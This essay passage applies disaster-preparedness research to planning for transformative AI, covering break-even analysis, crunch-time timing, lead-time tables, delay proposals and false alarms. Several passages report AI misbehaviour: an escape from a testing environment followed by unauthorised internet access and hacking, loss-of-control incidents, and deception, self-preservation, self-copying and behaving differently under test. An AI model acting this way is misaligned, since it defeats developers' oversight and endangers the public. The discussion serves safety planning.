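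### Does break-even analysis escape the guesses?

The obvious objection is that all these results depend on guesses. Jones has to guess the probability of extinction and the effect of spending, and multiplying two guesses by a very large loss can produce almost any answer. The usual reply is that a break-even figure shows what someone would have to believe to support a programme, without assuming that the effect is known. Critics can then say whether they believe it.

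A break-even calculation is useful when people can compare the required effect with evidence. According to its own study's figures, the European flood alert system would repay its cost by preventing about 0.1 per cent of flood damage, and researchers can look for an effect of that size in the floods of the next ten years. It is harder to judge whether an AI programme could achieve a required 1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but a person who thinks the chance is only 0.5 per cent can reject the programme at once.

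For extinction, the break-even test is almost too easy to pass, because $10 billion of research would only have to lower the risk by 3 in a million. Few people could confidently rule that out, but they couldn't confirm it either, or rule out that the research would raise the risk by as much. Many competing programmes would also pass, including some that achieve nothing, and a break-even figure can't rank them. To choose between research on AI systems' motives and better plans for shutting systems down, a government would still need to estimate how much risk each removes.

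## What do the disaster findings suggest about preparing for transformative AI?

AI safety planners have no benefit-cost ratios for ranking their projects, but they still have to decide what to do this year and what to leave until transformative AI is close. The most useful lesson from disasters is to finish slow preparations before a warning comes, because those preparations help most when little time is left. Findings that depend on long records, such as how much notice is enough, apply much less well to AI.

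### Now or near the end?

Some AI safety researchers expect most of the useful work to happen in "crunch time", the last months or years before transformative AI. By then they will be able to experiment on the dangerous systems or similar ones, whereas much of the early work had to be abstract. On this view, people should use the time before then to get safety researchers into the leading companies, learn the subjects they will need and practise picking up new tools quickly. They could also hold fire drills, in which a team spends a day or a week acting as if a company had just announced a breakthrough. They should also agree in advance on who will declare that crunch time has begun, because otherwise they may spend much of it arguing about that.

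Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI testing organisation METR, discussed a version of this plan in October 2025 with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *It's Crunch Time*, Cognitive Revolution's repost of the interview, describes the window as the period when AI could rapidly speed up its own development. AI companies say they will then redirect AI labour to security and to alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend, much as a town might promise to move staff to the levee when the river rises. But no company has committed to a particular share, and the pressure to use all of that labour to stay ahead of rivals could be irresistible.

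The case for early work starts from the same facts. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, accepted in 2014 that people see distant problems poorly. Research on a specific risk decades ahead may tackle the wrong problem, and Ord thought it could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But some work is worth more the sooner it happens:

- changing direction, if the field is heading the wrong way
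- training people and improving organisations
- recruiting, where one early hour might produce a hundred hours of later work
- research with many stages, each of which has to wait for the one before

Ord was least sure about research in stages, since examples from business suggest that it needs a head start of only a couple of years. Ord therefore advised concentrating on recruiting, training and choosing priorities for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so Ord's argument now favours research on specific risks more than it did.

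Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about the date. If AI comes soon, only people who are already working can help, so the total effort will be small and each extra person will matter more. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1 divided by the total. To compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of a few colleagues:

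0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

In the first model, the early date for transformative AI was only 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But people could see more clearly how to prepare for the early date, which made extra work on it 1.5 times as valuable. The late date would also receive ten times as much work in total, so extra work would add less there. Multiplying these three factors made extra work for the early date about three times as valuable. In a second model, which counted only how early work attracts more people to a field, work for the late date was 50% more valuable.

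Different guesses could easily reverse either result. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that people had probably neglected the early case.

Some questions also need answers before AI can help with them. Governments have to work out soon which of their checks on power will stop working as AI spreads, while deciding how to share out distant galaxies can wait. AI labour could make late work far cheaper, but if it has only an even chance of arriving in time to help with a given question, working on that question now keeps about half its value.

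Money saved for crunch time may also be lost before then. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, whose subtitle argues for spending more now, names the FTX Foundation as one of the philanthropic funders whose spending schedules matter. The foundation's money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both want trained people in the right places before transformative AI arrives. They differ mainly over how much direct research to do before then, which depends partly on when it will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years ahead. He told Wiblin that July that AI improving itself probably wouldn't make its abilities grow explosively. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes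 the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

Because the range is so wide, it makes sense to do some work for each case. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about 1 in 5, so a slow project like that would probably still be useful. Preparations can also go out of date, and Ord advises against plans that rely on today's particular companies, governments and technologies.

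### Do AI warnings help people who know what to do?

In the German floods, warnings saved money only for households that knew how to respond. Warnings about AI could help in the same way only if an effective response exists and the people warned can learn it beforehand. German households had generations of floods to learn from, but nobody has ever responded to an AI catastrophe, so nobody has seen which responses work.

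The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts by itself. It finds no consensus on which abilities could lead to this or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment may also fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

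To address each of these gaps, they recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. They also recommend that developers write procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

China has gone further in its written plans. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September set four severity levels for incidents at AI services and divide the work into the four phases China uses for natural disasters, from prevention to reconstruction. Most of China's AI rules, however, deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures.

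Zhang and colleagues propose frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to take specific safety measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. By analogy, they say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. In disaster terms, such a policy is mostly mitigation, with a warning system that signals when the developer should do more of it.

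*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States hold regular exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profits. It also calls for updated incident response instructions and for contingency plans that would let officials act faster. The report argues for starting early because effective protection takes time to develop, which is also true of flood defences.

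Rules on reporting incidents may use up much of the lead time. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's gives 72 hours for safety incidents, and the European Union's voluntary code gives two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Those deadlines may suit a problem that develops over weeks, but a cyberattack could be over before the first report is due.

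AI companies are rehearsing too, though partly for the political aftermath of a disaster. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could shape the laws that followed. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable.

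AI developers could learn from small incidents, as German households did from earlier floods. According to CNAS, on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated testing environment. The models gained unauthorised access to the internet and used it for hacking. If a developer publishes how it noticed such an escape and what stopped it, others can practise the same response. Floods don't adapt to people's preparations, but a more capable AI system might get round a response that stopped a weaker one, so the lesson may not last.

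The lack of a record strengthens the case for general preparations over detailed plans for one scenario. General preparations include giving a named person the authority to switch a system off, testing the contact list, and setting money aside. The lack of a record also strengthens the case for mitigation over response, because nobody should count on a response that has never been tried.

### When four months of setup matter

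The gains from flood and tornado warnings level off because people finish the few things they can do. The gains from AI warnings would level off for the same reason only if there were few useful things to do. That may be the case for some tasks, such as securing a system, where another week of warning adds little once a company has cut the system's internet access and changed its passwords. Researchers probably won't run out of useful work in this way, because one result tends to raise further questions.

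Even for research, the value of preparing depends on how long the window is. For example, a hypothetical safety team might need four months of setup, such as hiring people, getting security clearances and gaining access to computers, before it could begin useful work on a task.

| Length of the window | Useful time if setup starts with the window | Useful time if setup is already done | Increase |
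|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 3 months | from nothing |
| 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 200% |
| 12 months | 8 months | 12 months | 50% |
| 36 months | 32 months | 36 months | 12.5% |

Early setup gains the team four months in each of the three longer windows. If every month of work is worth the same, it doesn't matter which of those windows the team expects. The case for preparing with a short window in mind depends on diminishing returns. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of the work adds an equal chance of success, early setup is worth about nine times as much in a 6-month window as in a 36-month one. If the team gives the 6-month window a 20 per cent chance and the 36-month window an 80 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of the value of its preparation comes from the less likely 6-month window.

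This conclusion can reverse if the research achieves nothing until the team has done ten months of useful work. Early setup then makes no difference in a 6-month window, where the research fails regardless, or in a 36-month window, where it succeeds regardless. It matters only if the window lasts between 10 and 14 months. A team should therefore ask how much work each task needs before it produces anything, and prepare first for tasks that produce results within weeks.

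The example also assumes that the team sets up the right thing. If there is a 50% chance that new technology makes the early setup useless, the expected useful time in a 6-month window is four months instead of six, which is still twice what the team would have without preparing.

### Buying time

AI developers can postpone their own models, which sets AI apart from hazards such as hurricanes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what the systems are doing, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong, so the risk isn't fixed. This strengthens the case for mitigation, because the people who create the hazard can also reduce it. It also means that planners can spend resources on delay.

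Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy.

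To estimate how much time this gains, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one company's pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | about 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
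| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period applies to every new model, so it keeps slowing the process by which each model helps to build the next. These are modelled estimates with wide margins of error, and there is no past episode to test them against. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, while the estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait relies on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement to a model.

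Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days could also be right, because it measures how much time the world gains rather than how much Anthropic gives up. The delay may help more with protecting the new model's weights, where it could provide the full six weeks because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. It does little for other safety research. In the invented 6-month window, three extra days raise the unprepared team's useful time from 2 months to about 2.1.

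A two-month delay would double that team's useful time, from 2 months to 4. If the team had already done its setup, the same delay would take it from 6 months to 8, only a third more. Early preparation and delay are therefore partly substitutes, and people who have prepared least gain most from a delay.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another said that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work. If so, the additional safety researchers may matter more than the additional time.

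The larger dispute is about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Waiting periods of a few months might be enough if the gains from safety research level off that quickly, but they would be only a start if the gains keep growing for years. We can't tell which is true from floods and tornadoes, because the gains from longer warnings of those disasters level off for reasons that have nothing to do with research.

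Laws need setup time too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The government could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. They would cover half of a 36-month window that opened the day the bill passed, and none of a 12-month window. This delay is a strong reason to write the rules before the evidence is complete and to let the most urgent ones start sooner. The White House has moved faster on one point by giving leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

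### False alarms that nobody can count

People who want early earthquake alerts have to accept many false ones. The same trade-off applies to AI if the evidence becomes clearer as the danger gets closer, which seems likely but isn't certain. On Ord's estimate of a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, preparing for that case would look unnecessary four times out of five. Cotton-Barratt saw how discouraging this could be, since it is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste afterwards.

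Missed dates can also discredit the people who gave the warning. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major AI event within 6 to 12 months. If none has happened by the end of October 2027, critics will remember the prediction. Ord expects a similar loss of credibility for *AI 2027*, a scenario that its writers meant as an illustration but many news outlets reported as a forecast. The American tornado data suggest that lost trust can lead to deaths. AI forecasters can limit the loss of trust by giving a range of dates with probabilities, as Ord does, instead of a single year.

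False alarms about AI are harder to recognise than false alarms about the weather. When no tornado comes, everyone can see that the warning was wrong, because sheltering doesn't stop tornadoes. If a company holds back a model after an alarming test and nothing bad happens, the alarm may have been false or the delay may have worked. Nobody can then count hits, misses and false alarms, as Verkade and Werner did in Glasgow, or learn from experience where to set the threshold.

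The signs themselves are in dispute. Somani and colleagues list deception, self-preservation and self-copying as warning signs researchers have identified in advanced models. But they note that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that independent evaluators have done little to check developers' results. A dispute like this can use up the lead time, just as a duty officer's hesitation does before a flood. This strengthens the case for relying less on warnings and more on measures that work without them.

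Developers can also agree on thresholds before they see test results, when they don't yet have a finished model to sell. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, with two thresholds. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. As in a phased flood response, developers can take cheap steps, such as an extra audit or a drill, on weak evidence and leave costly ones until the evidence is stronger.

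Waiting is dangerous, however, if the loss might be permanent. A society that could never recover from one missed warning should act on weaker evidence than the cost-loss rule suggests, and accept more false alarms. It should still limit them, because delaying AI also delays its benefits, and repeated unnecessary halts might lead people to ignore a necessary one.

### Which project comes next?

For natural disasters, a high average return doesn't show where to spend the next dollar. This finding carries over to AI more easily than the others because it follows from diminishing returns and doesn't depend on a record of past events. It would fail only if returns on AI safety work didn't diminish as more people joined, which nobody has measured.

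Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough way to compare different kinds of AI preparation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people work on testing AI models and 20 work on containing a system that has escaped. If the two problems are equally likely to matter and nobody knows how hard either one is, the next person adds ten times as much by working on containment, even if testing has the better record so far. Projects within a field also differ a great deal, and Cotton-Barratt points out that an unusually good opportunity in either the early or the late case will often be worth more than a typical one in the other.

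Some projects are worth little without others. For example, a test for dangerous abilities achieves nothing if no result would make anyone act, and nobody can use an emergency plan without a way to tell when to start it. Planners should therefore compare combinations of projects, as with flood warnings and training, instead of judging each project alone. According to Somani and colleagues, developers already have tests and monitoring but no agreed threshold for an emergency. Agreeing on one might make the existing tests more useful at little expense, but only if a response is ready.

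The right mix also depends on whether people could recover. If a cyberattack shut down banks or power stations, engineers could restart them, so backup systems and repair crews are worth paying for. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no recovery, and a response could help only in the short time before the loss became permanent. Nearly all the effort against that danger should go to mitigation and to warnings early enough to stop the system, because rehearsing how to deal with Congress the day after a cyberattack does nothing to prevent a permanent loss of control.
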